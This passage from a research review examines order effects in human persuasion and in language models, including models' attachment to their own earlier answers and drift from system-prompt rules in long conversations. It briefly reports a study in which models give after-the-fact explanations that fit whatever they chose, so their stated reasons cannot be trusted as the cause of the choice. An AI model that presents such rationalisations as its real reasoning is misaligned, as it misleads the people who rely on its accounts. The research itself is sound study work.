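| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
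| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

This is a recency effect, the reverse of what Asch found in people. The separate ratings are the better comparison with his experiment because he read the two orders to different groups, though Hämäläinen treats the choice between two candidates as the closer copy. That choice also adds a complication, because the model can compare the two lists directly and detect that they match.

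A five-point scale hides small differences, so the many ties don't prove that order had no influence in those cases. The models also had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. GPT-4o switched from primacy to recency on the same 200 pairs, which is evidence against a fixed preference for early or late words. Without the second task, it would have been easy to read too much into the first task's resemblance to human primacy.

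### A simulated courtroom

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, ran mock trials with language models. They turned records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and had a language model rate the strength of each. Other models then played the court. They saw the evidence in three equal stages, with the earlier pieces still in view, and decided after each stage whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

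Cheng and colleagues report that conviction rates were higher when the strong evidence came first and fell sharply when weak evidence followed it. They conclude that the models have a primacy bias and discount late evidence that contradicts an earlier commitment.

The sharp fall does not support that conclusion, because a large drop means that the late evidence had a large effect. A court that discounted late evidence would stay close to its first opinion. In the worked example above, the fall in belief from 0.80 to 0.32 after the second item was a recency effect.

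The conviction rates that Cheng and colleagues tabulate also don't settle the question, because they come from the first stage, when the two groups had seen different evidence. GPT-5, instructed to update as a Bayesian would, convicted in 87.0% of cases after the strongest third of the evidence and in 21.9% after the weakest third. This 65-point gap is not an order effect, since any sensible court would also convict more often on stronger evidence.

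The test for an order effect compares conviction rates at the third stage, when both versions of the court have seen all the evidence. A higher rate with the strong evidence first is a primacy effect, even if the rate fell steeply along the way, and a lower rate is a recency effect. A fall alone could occur with either effect or with none, since both orders could reach the same final rate, one from above and the other from below.

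The fall could also come from averaging the evidence, which has nothing to do with order. Suppose the late evidence points only slightly to guilt. A Bayesian should become a little more confident of guilt, because even weak evidence adds to the case. Someone who averages should become less confident, just as adding a 60 to a set of 90s lowers the mean. But the trial records also contain evidence for the defence, which should make a court less inclined to convict. Separating these explanations would require a version in which every piece of evidence favours guilt and only its strength varies.

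### Evidence for scientific hypotheses

A cleaner test keeps the evidence fixed and moves one piece of it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. Each prompt had ten experimental results, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. The supporting result appeared in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the neutral ones stayed in the same order.

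The bias is measured in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A bias of +1 means that the odds are about 26% higher when the supporting result comes first than when it comes later. The right-hand column shows the probability that each bias would produce in a model that would otherwise answer 50%.

| Model | Bias towards the first position (decibans) | Answer in place of 50% |
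|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | 56% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | +0.69 | 54% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | 51% |
| Ibis0, answering directly | +0.18 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48% |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | 48% |

Ibis0 is Igoe and colleagues' own set of models, which they made by training Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. Four of the models showed primacy, two showed slight recency, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect either way. Writing out its reasoning before answering shifted a model by about half a deciban towards recency, both before and after the special training. (For the original Qwen3, the uncertainty around this shift almost reaches zero.)

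The effects are small, but this design would not detect the recency that Hogarth and Einhorn predicted, which requires evidence both for and against a claim. In their evaluation mode, a neutral item has a rating of zero and leaves the belief unchanged, so a single informative item should have the same effect in any position.

Igoe and colleagues did test opposing evidence, by pairing a supporting result with a mirror image that pointed the other way. They checked whether the two together moved the model by the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3, the combined effect differed from that sum by 7.54 decibans when it answered directly and by 2.87 when it reasoned first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was only 0.26. But the researchers averaged the two orders of each pair to cancel out order effects. Without the averaging, the same data would directly test the worked example.

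The models also overreacted to evidence. If a model's revisions are the right size, evidence that makes it double its odds on a hypothesis should really double the odds that the hypothesis is true. On a scale where 1 means the right size and lower values mean overreaction, the models scored from 0.13 to 0.89. At 0.13, the revisions are about eight times too large. Overreaction produces an order effect if the amount of exaggeration depends on what the model already believes, as in Hogarth and Einhorn's equation. A model that exaggerated every item equally could still reach the same total in any order.

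### Confidence as observations build up

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere. They then added points one at a time and tracked the models' accuracy and confidence, measuring confidence by the probability of the tokens in each answer. They presented the same set of points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order.

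The models' confidence fell at first and then recovered, and the order of the points affected when it was lowest. Confidence reached its low sooner when informative points came first. Starting with uninformative points delayed the low and kept the models confident for longer in predictions they had hardly revised. In some runs, Lei and Cooper inserted a point that contradicted the others. Accuracy then dropped abruptly, and it recovered least when the contradiction came late, because fewer good points followed.

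Lei and Cooper argue that the dip comes from the models, not the data, because each new point can only reduce the number of curves that fit. That doesn't quite follow, because a Bayesian who strongly expects a straight line should lose confidence when a third point falls off it, even though fewer curves now fit.

The final state is better evidence of a departure from Bayes. The order of the points carried no information about the curve, so an ideal reasoner would have ignored it, but the language models' final state depended on it. As a control, Lei and Cooper gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for predicting a curve from a few observations, and it reached the same final state in any order.

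### Does a chatbot judge step by step?

A chatbot that answers every message gives a new opinion after each piece of evidence, as a step-by-step judge does, but it may not form those opinions in the same way. In Hogarth and Einhorn's account, a human judge carries forward a belief and doesn't go back to the evidence behind it. A language model has all the earlier evidence in its context window, along with its own earlier answers, so it could work out each answer afresh from the whole text. It would then be an end-of-sequence judge, even though it reports an opinion at every turn.

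How the theory applies to a language model depends on how much the model relies on its last answer. If the model starts from that answer and adjusts it, the theory predicts recency for mixed evidence, and an objection should have more effect when the previous answer was more confident. If the model works from the whole text, asking for its opinion at every turn should make little difference.

An experimenter could test this by presenting the same mixed evidence in both orders, once with a question after each piece and once with a single question at the end. A wider gap between the orders when a question follows each piece would suggest step-by-step adjustment. More directly, the experimenter could edit the model's previous answer and leave the evidence unchanged. In the worked example, the second item removes 60% of the current belief, so raising the first answer by 10 points should raise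 the final one by 4 if the model adjusts from its earlier answer, and should have no effect if the model ignores it.

None of the four language-model experiments makes this comparison. Hämäläinen asked for each judgement only once, as did Igoe and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues and Lei and Cooper revealed the evidence in stages but did not compare the results with those of a model that gave its opinion only at the end. An earlier answer might also have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts, because models sometimes defend their earlier answers, which would favour the first item.

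The theory applies less directly to instructions, because a rule such as "never use bullet points" is not evidence for a hypothesis. But a model could in effect treat each message as evidence of what the user wants. In a long chat, the evaluation mode would then count messages unrelated to the rule as zero, leaving the rule at full strength however many there were. With averaging, each unrelated message would dilute the rule, just as added text dilutes a rule's share of evenly spread attention.

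Averaging therefore fits Gamage's finding that failures rose with the amount of text, which the evaluation mode can't explain. But unless tool descriptions carry more weight than neutral padding, averaging can't explain why the padding did less harm.

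## When thought or commitment makes a first position resist later messages

The belief-adjustment model treats an opinion as a number that each new item raises or lowers. But people also argue with what they read. Someone who has just thought through a good case for a policy already has reasons to use against the opposing case. They may also have told a friend that they support the policy, which makes it awkward to change sides. Thought and commitment can each make a first position harder to change, even if the person remembers everything they read.

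Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that whether people show primacy or recency depends on elaboration, which is how much they think about the arguments in a message. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposing messages and the personal relevance of the topic, since people think harder about things that affect them. The first message had more influence on the final judgement when relevance was high, and the second had more when relevance was low.

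The usual explanation is that careful readers form an opinion during the first message and then look for reasons to keep it, while less attentive readers form one only when asked, when the latest message is the easiest to recall. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman, 2016) describes a mock-jury experiment that fits this explanation. One side introduced an ambiguous videotaped confession and explained what it meant, and the other side then argued that it meant the opposite. Jurors who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, tended to keep the first interpretation, while the others relied more on the second.

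Elaboration supplies something that the forgetting model lacked. Suppose each message would move opinion by *m* on its own. By the time of the judgement, the first message keeps a fraction *r* of its influence, and thinking about it has weakened the second by a fraction *b*. Then

lean towards the first side = *r m* − (1 − *b*) *m* = *m* (*r* + *b* − 1)

Primacy appears when the resistance the first message has created, *b*, is greater than the influence it has lost, 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the second side wins when *b* is 0.1 and the first side wins when *b* is 0.4. If *b* is zero, the first side can't win, which is why Miller and Campbell needed unequal decay to get primacy.

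### Arguments grouped by side

This explanation requires the first message to stay one-sided long enough for a reader to settle on a view. In 2001 Richard Petty and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. In two studies, people read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy, and only some versions grouped the arguments under a label for each side. One study looked at personal relevance and the other at need for cognition.

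People who were more motivated to think were more prone to primacy than less motivated people when the arguments were grouped, and more prone to recency when they weren't. Whether careful thought favours the first position therefore depends on how the arguments are presented. A reader who meets both sides mixed together has little chance to form an early opinion and defend it, and a careful reader may keep revising until the end.

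In a trial, closing speeches come in blocks, while cross-examination puts the two sides' points next to each other. Haugtvedt and Wegener's result should therefore apply better to the speeches.

The ability to think about arguments may matter as much as the motivation to do so. Mozuraitis and colleagues gave 32 students four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and another four for and four against genetic engineering in food. Each side filled one screen, and the students could not go back. Among students with low scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension, attitudes shifted about one point further in favour, on a seven-point scale, when the favourable arguments came last than when they came first. Among those with high scores, order made practically no difference.

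Need for cognition did not change the order effect, even though the arguments were in blocks. Mozuraitis and colleagues suggest this was because each argument in the second block directly answered one in the first, so the second block may have looked like a rebuttal. An experiment with 32 people could also easily miss a moderate effect. The weaker readers remembered proportionally more of the latest block, but this imbalance did not predict the size of the order effect. Memory was also a poor predictor of opinion in Wilson and Miller's experiment.

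### How early information colours later information

Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, offer a theory of how an early opinion affects the way a reader interprets later information. The reader draws conclusions from the first piece of information, and revising them takes more effort than interpreting the next piece to fit. The reader therefore assimilates later information to the early conclusions where possible. If the contradiction is too obvious, the theory predicts contrast, in which the reader interprets the later information as more opposed to the first than it is.

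The first piece of information has neither effect unless it is relevant to the second. In one experiment, people learned that a restaurant used only fresh ingredients and then that it had a small menu. They viewed the small menu more favourably than they otherwise would have because they believed restaurants with few dishes serve fresher food. Learning that the restaurant has no customer parking, by contrast, shouldn't change what anyone thinks of its ingredients.

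Another experiment shows that assimilation depends on order. People found moderately strong arguments for a traffic project more convincing if they had already learned that a majority, rather than a minority, supported them. Learning this after reading the arguments made no such difference. Asch had proposed much the same thing for single words.

The evidence for contrast is weaker. Linne and colleagues gave 206 people four arguments about abolishing cash. The first was either for or against, and the other three were ordered either from the strongest to a neutral one or the reverse. The table shows average attitudes to abolition on a scale from 1 to 7.

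| First argument | Later arguments | Strongest one comes next | Neutral one comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | For | 4.43 | 3.83 |
| For | Against | 4.02 | 4.14 |
| Against | Against | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| For | For | 4.46 | 4.29 |

The researchers predicted that the 4.43 group would be the most favourable and the 4.02 group the least. The overall pattern fitted their predictions (p = .034), but it explained only about 2% of the variation between people. The 4.43 group only tied with people who had read nothing but favourable arguments, and the 4.02 group was more favourable than both groups that had read only unfavourable ones. A strong reply may therefore work better when it comes immediately after the argument it opposes, as in the top row. But with about 26 people in each group, even that gap of 0.6 could be chance.

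### Stating an opinion between the two sides

Commitment might protect an opinion that a person has hardly thought about. In a 1957 Yale experiment, Hovland, Campbell and Brock had people state their opinion after hearing one side of an issue and before hearing the other. Only a public statement clearly protected the first side's influence. So knowing that other people had seen the opinion probably mattered more than writing it down.

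Commitment can also keep people's behaviour from changing even when their beliefs change. In *Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964), some people committed themselves to a position before receiving a message that opposed it. This was the only group in which the message changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour, a result that a questionnaire about opinions alone would not have shown.

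Commitment can also work in the later message's favour, as three experiments in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) show. The 1,124 participants, recruited in Germany through online panels, all believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Most read two texts. One described individual studies that favoured homeopathy, and the other explained the scientific consensus that the evidence as a whole shows no benefit beyond placebo. After each text, they rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was.

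In all three experiments, more people gave up their belief when the favourable studies came first and the consensus second. This recency effect was 16 percentage points in the first experiment, 15 in the second and 18 in the third.

The third experiment also included groups that read both texts without rating anything in between. In those groups, the favourable-first order did 3 points worse, which was not a significant difference. The interaction between order and whether participants gave an intermediate rating was significant (p = .012), though the researchers had not preregistered this exploratory analysis.

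The proposed explanation is that people want to be consistent. Believers who had just read favourable studies rated the research as fairly trustworthy, at 5.35 out of 7 in the first experiment, compared with 4.81 among those who had just read the consensus. They then read that this same research, taken as a whole, contradicted their belief. Rejecting the research would have meant taking back the rating they had just given. In the other order, people could dismiss the consensus by rating the research as untrustworthy, and the favourable studies they read afterwards gave them no reason to revise their belief.

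Commitment therefore protects whatever the person has affirmed, which may not be the position in the first message. These believers had affirmed their trust in a field of research, and the second message relied on that trust, but it did not persuade everyone. Average trust fell after the consensus text, and the people who kept their belief in homeopathy seem to have been the ones who lowered their rating of the research.

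The paper suggests that the rating may also have made people judge step by step, which should produce recency with mixed evidence. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could change the question asked between the texts from "Is this research trustworthy?" to "Does homeopathy work?". People who had read the favourable studies first would then commit themselves to the claim that the consensus denies. If consistency matters most, they should resist the consensus, but if step-by-step judgement does, the last text should still have more influence.

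In the 1957 results, stating an opinion publicly made it more resistant to later messages, which fits the consistency explanation better than the step-by-step one. But the two sets of results don't fit together perfectly, because people gave the homeopathy ratings in an online survey with no obvious audience. People may also want to appear consistent to themselves, but then stating an opinion anonymously should have offered some protection in 1957 too.

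### When a model can see its earlier answer

An experimenter can delete a language model's earlier answers from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to run an experiment that would be impossible with people. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld the other model's answer. Gemma could then change its answer. The researchers left its first answer in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

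The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser's answer was withheld, the model never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in it rose even though it had received no new information.

The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as much as an ideal Bayesian's would have after opposing advice, but rose only 1.1 times as much after supporting advice.

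For example, suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds on the answer start at 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.3/0.7 to account for the advice gives 1.7 to 1, or 63%, so the ideal drop in confidence is 17 points. A drop 2.58 times as large leaves the model at about 36%, so it switches answers.

This calculation changes when the model can see its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that seeing it adds about 21 points of confidence and that, apart from this boost, the model reacts to opposing advice 2.0 times as strongly as it ideally would. The model in the example would drop to 46%, gain 21 points and end at 67%, close to the correct 63%. Similarly, the model's actual confidence after opposing advice was on average about 9 points too high when it could see its answer and 30 points too low when it could not. Deleting a chatbot's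 earlier answers could therefore make its judgement worse, by removing a bias that offsets its overreaction to opposing advice.

Three further experiments narrow down the cause of the attachment:

- The model might simply have copied the visible answer. To check, the experimenters asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real one. It was therefore still reading the question, although it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.
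- Text in the context window might outweigh knowledge that the model learned in training. But the attachment was just as strong when the cities were invented and the model had to look up their latitudes in the prompt.
- Any earlier answer might have had the same effect, whoever gave it. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model, the attachment disappeared. The model changed it in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

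The last result is the closest to human commitment. The same words in the same place had an effect only when the model treated them as its own, so neither attention to position nor interference can explain the effect.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were also more likely to keep answers they could see. All these models are now old, and the questions had only two or four possible answers, so the exact percentages won't apply to current chatbots.

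### An answer's effect on the next question

In a real conversation, a model rarely has to answer the same question twice. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether an answer also affects the answers to different questions. The questions came in pairs, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong made two versions of each conversation, identical except for a single token, "Yes" or "No", in the model's first reply, and measured how this changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question.

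The first answer affected the second in all 22 open models, typically changing the probability by 6 to 22 percentage points, but the direction of the effect varied. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair, while in Llama-3.1-8B it did so for only 19% of pairs.

A shift in the opposite direction can still be consistent. Someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But one model's behaviour is hard to explain in this way. A first "Yes" from a version of Qwen3-4B raised the chance of a second "Yes" for 12% of question pairs when the model answered as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. The questions were related in the same way in both cases, so the instructions must have changed how the model used its earlier answer.

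Armstrong also found that each answer shifted the model's internal state along a direction that was largely the same across topics. When Armstrong removed that direction from a range of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most or all of it. How a model responded to the direction varied with its size, training and prompt, so it is misleading to think of a model as having a fixed amount of "commitment" that always favours its first position.

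The commitment also seems to begin when the choice appears in the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a game in which the model is supposed to have made a secret choice. Once a choice was in the context, the models gave it about 99.9% probability when asked what the choice was. There was no sign that the choice had existed before then. The models also explained their choices afterwards in ways that fitted whatever they had chosen, so a confident explanation is not evidence that the model had that reason before it chose.

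### Does longer reasoning weaken order effects?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user or developer can often set its length. This reasoning looks like elaboration. In people, more elaboration strengthens the first message's influence when arguments come in blocks and weakens it when they don't, so longer reasoning might strengthen or weaken that influence in a model.

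On questions with a correct answer, reasoning usually makes position matter less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct option of multiple-choice questions in each position from A to D and compared accuracy. When Qwen3-235B answered directly, the gap between its best and worst positions was 12.1 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it to 2.7. For DeepSeek-V4 the gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4, though V3.2's accuracy became more even in its full thinking mode. Thinking modes also made accuracy depend less on position when the answer was in one of 20 documents.

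A model that works out the correct answer doesn't need to rely on position, so these results may reflect better problem-solving more than fairer weighing of both sides. For choices that depend on preferences, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning increased position bias in all four small models it tested. On a scale where zero means no bias, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.17 to 2.63, and two others also became more biased in the same direction. Qwen3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias towards the other position. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more predictable, which may have turned a slight preference for one position into a strong one.

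Order can affect a model's choice even when its reasoning is good. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Some picked the original in one order but not the other. Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, yet in 92% of the cases it got right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. So it could usually spot the flaw, but whether it acted on it depended on which design came first. Several models also reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original came second, including on pairs they got right in both orders.

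Order can change the length of the reasoning, so a correlation between length and bias is hard to interpret. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values influence their estimates, found that longer reasoning went with less bias in most of the models. But most of them also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, and those cases had less bias anyway. A proper test has to set the amount of reasoning and check that the setting works.

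Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six biases in seven models with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens. Raising the limit increased Claude Haiku 4.5's average reasoning from zero to 620 tokens, but its overall bias did not fall. GPT-5.1 wrote about the same amount at every limit above zero, and two other models often exceeded the lowest of those limits. No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more.

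Two of the six biases are relevant here, although Kraishan did not vary the order of messages. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. It appeared in every model, and more reasoning did not reduce it. The other was escalation of commitment, in which people keep backing a course of action because they chose it earlier. All seven models leaned slightly the other way, though not reliably across the five scenarios. This need not conflict with Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers, because the earlier commitment in Kraishan's test was part of a scenario in the prompt, and Gemma did not show that tendency with answers it took to be someone else's.

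None of these studies repeats Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiment with a model. The closest is the hypothesis test by Igoe and colleagues, in which reasoning moved models slightly towards recency, but their prompts had only one informative result, with nothing on the other side. A direct test would give a model a balanced case with the arguments either grouped by side or mixed, in both orders and at several levels of reasoning. If models resemble people, more reasoning should favour the first side when the arguments are grouped and the last side when they are mixed.

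There is reason to doubt that careful thought will make models resist later messages the way it can make people resist them. A person who thinks carefully about the first message does so before the second arrives, so the early opinion can influence how they read the rest. A model that receives both messages in one prompt starts its written reasoning only after it has read both, and it can refer back to either. A chat in which the model replies after each message is a closer match, because the model writes its first reply before the second message arrives. But that reply also states a position, so the experimenter would need to separate the effect of having reasoned early from the effect of having stated a position. One way would be to delete the conclusion from the first reply and keep the reasoning, or to delete the reasoning and keep the conclusion.

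### What a visible answer has in common with human commitment

A person's stated opinion and a model's visible answer can both make later objections less effective. The effect depends on more than the content of the statement. In the 1957 experiment, it depended on whether people's opinions were public, while Gemma's tendency to keep an answer depended on whose answer it was.

Commitment probably has different causes in people and in models. The model in the latitude experiment had no audience whose good opinion it could lose. Human commitment also works partly through discomfort at inconsistency, which Leon Festinger named cognitive dissonance in 1957, and these experiments don't show that a model feels it. People can't make others forget a public statement they regret, but replacing a model's answer with "xx" removes its commitment.

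Kumaran and colleagues interpret the attachment as a drive for self-consistency. They also suggest that a model may treat its visible answer as a sign of the evidence behind it, much as a person who has forgotten the details of a decision may trust that they had good reasons for it. That trust makes sense when the evidence is no longer available, but Gemma still had the question and could have worked out the answer again. Training is another possible source, because people in ordinary text mostly stand by what they have just said, and a model that learns to continue such text would learn to do the same. No experiment here tests this directly, although Armstrong's three base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, were more likely than their finished versions to follow one "Yes" with another.

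A model doesn't affirm an instruction just by receiving it. Someone else wrote the system prompt, so Gemma's tendency to stick with its own answers gives no direct reason to expect a model to keep following a developer's rule. But each reply the model writes becomes one of its own earlier answers, whether it follows the rule or breaks it. Replies that follow a requirement could therefore help it persist. Replies that obey a prohibition contain less evidence of it, because a reply without bullet points doesn't state a position on bullet points.

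## How far models drift from early instructions

A developer who forbids bullet points in a system prompt may want to know how often the model will still comply twenty or a hundred messages later. Finding out takes a fixed rule, a conversation that leaves the rule alone, and a test of compliance at several depths. If *C*(*n*) is the share of replies that follow the rule at the *n*th exchange, where an exchange is one user message and the model's reply, then

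drift from exchange *m* to exchange *n* = *C*(*m*) − *C*(*n*)

The subtraction separates drift from a failure to follow instructions from the start. In Gamage's experiment, GPT-4o-mini broke at least one of the eight formatting rules in every response at every depth, so it didn't drift by this measure. When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay in a single prompt, it wrote 326 words, but this wasn't drift either because there was no earlier conversation.

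### Testing compliance without disturbing the conversation

A test can change the behaviour it measures. At every exchange, Ma and Liu asked their models to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the original facts, and each answer put those facts back into the recent text. Li and colleagues avoided this by swapping in their probe questions only after a conversation was over, so no later round contained a probe or its answer. Gamage used a separate set of conversations for each depth.

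Measured compliance also depends on the probe. For some of their system prompts, Li and colleagues wrote questions that tempt the model to break the rule, such as asking a chatbot that was told to be joyful what its most disappointing experience was. A tempting question reveals failures that a neutral one would miss, but also lowers compliance at every depth. Compliance levels from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the rules are similar.

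Software can check for bullet points or a particular language, but many rules require a judge, usually another language model. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* used 38 research briefs with hard constraints and asked models to restate the brief during the conversation, to separate recalling a constraint from obeying it. The rate at which models broke constraints they could restate was above 50% for four of the seven models according to one judge and for six according to the other. Both judges' ratings showed that pressure from the user affected adherence, so that result depends less on the choice of judge.

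A model that is breaking down can also appear to drift. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, simulated ten-minute conversations with four models that can listen and speak at once. One of them, Moshi, failed to respond in time in 12.7% of cases in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth. Another, PersonaPlex, fell from 4.90 to 1.08 on a five-point scale of conversation quality. The models were losing the ability to converse at all, which is long-context degradation. A compliance score alone could be badly misleading here, because a silent model would obey every prohibition while failing every requirement. As an informal check that the model was still working, Gamage asked it an arithmetic question after each test.

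### When a change is warranted

When a model starts following a rule less often, that counts as drift only if nobody has withdrawn the rule. A message that neither mentions the rule nor conflicts with it doesn't withdraw it. Whether a user can withdraw a rule depends on who gave it. A user can withdraw their own request for short answers, either directly or by asking for a full chapter, but asking for a password doesn't withdraw a developer's ban on revealing passwords.

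In one of Ma and Liu's conversations, the setup gave a project's codename as AlphaStarFish, and the user later proposed changing it to BetaFish. GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification, which Ma and Liu count as adherence to the original instruction. Asking was sensible, because it wasn't clear whether the user had the authority to rename the project. But if the project belonged to the user, adopting the new name without asking would also have been right, and a test that accepted only the old name would wrongly count that as drift.

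An experimenter can distinguish drift from obedience to a later instruction by using two conversations that are identical until a late message, in which the user either withdraws the rule or says something unrelated. A model that breaks the rule only after the withdrawal is following instructions. If it breaks the rule in both conversations, it has either drifted or never complied, and a test earlier in the conversation can show which. If it keeps to the rule in both, it has failed to act on the withdrawal, but it would still get a perfect score in a study that measured only drift.

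Some instructions also expire without anyone withdrawing them. "Write like Shakespeare" at the top of a request for a poem may apply to that poem alone. Experimenters need to make clear how long an instruction should apply, or they risk counting a model's reasonable interpretation as a failure.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues were the first to measure drift systematically. They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering how to answer multiple-choice questions, what character to play, how to format answers, which facts to remember and which language to speak. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with randomly paired prompts, average compliance fell gradually over eight rounds. They also tested GPT-3.5.

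The chatbots also picked up each other's instructions. When Li and colleagues tested a chatbot with its partner's probe question instead of its own, its score on the partner's rule rose over the conversation. A chatbot told to speak French might become more cheerful while talking to one told to be joyful. This complicates the main result, because a model could lose its own instruction by adopting a competing one. Li and colleagues therefore tested a partner with no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions weren't responsible for the drift.

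Both models date from 2023, and two chatbots talking to each other may drift in ways that a human user would interrupt. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several later studies that found falling compliance elsewhere, including one by Robinette and colleagues (2026) in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures.

### Requirements and prohibitions

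Gamage's study is the most detailed on how well models follow different rules. It comprises 4,416 trials with 12 models at six depths. Gamage counts a whole exchange as one turn, so turn 25 is the 25th user message and the reply to it. The model investigates a fault in a web application under the eight rules from the policy file. At the tested turn, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and software checks the report against each rule.

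Three of the rules require an opening "STATUS:", a closing "audit OK" tag and a particular incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

In the headline result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. These figures come from the version of the experiment without extra tool descriptions, which neither the paper's abstract nor Gamage's conference abstract makes clear. With the tool descriptions added, compliance with the ban fell from 50% to 43% over the same turns. The extra text lowered early compliance, which left less room for a decline, and by turn 25 compliance was 20% in both versions.

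Gamage reports results for individual rules in four of the models. The table shows compliance at turns 5 and 25 in the version without extra tools.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with the audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
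| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Compliance with most of the prohibitions barely changed, although Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less over time but keep following requirements. Compliance fell sharply only for the ban on bullet points, in Mistral and Qwen, and the ban on code blocks, in Mistral. Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 30 trials.

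The models also followed the requirements less reliably than the headline result suggests. Qwen left out the audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron often broke all three requirements at turn 5 and followed them better later, which is the opposite of drift. Averaged over the six depths in this version, Nemotron broke requirements 16% of the time and prohibitions 9%, while Qwen broke requirements 21% of the time and prohibitions 15%. Only Mistral broke prohibitions more often than requirements, at 18% against 1%.

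High compliance with a prohibition is also hard to interpret. Incident reports usually contain bullet points, so the rule against them makes the model give up something it would normally do. But if a model would avoid the first person in 97% of such reports anyway, 97% compliance doesn't show whether it is following the rule. Every version of the experiment included the rules, so there is no baseline. Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the gap, because the incident number and the bullet points were both classed as hard. But that classification was made in advance, and a rule doesn't look hard if three of the four models never broke it in this version after turn 5, or at all.

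Gemma 4 31B hardly drifted. It used bullet points in only 2 of 363 trials and broke no other rule, so even the rule against bullet points, which the other models broke most often, doesn't have to weaken over a long conversation.

For the other eight models, Gamage reports only whether a response broke any of the rules. Without the extra tools, the share of responses that broke at least one rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 16% to 27%, and GPT-4.1's varied between 3% and 33% with no clear trend.

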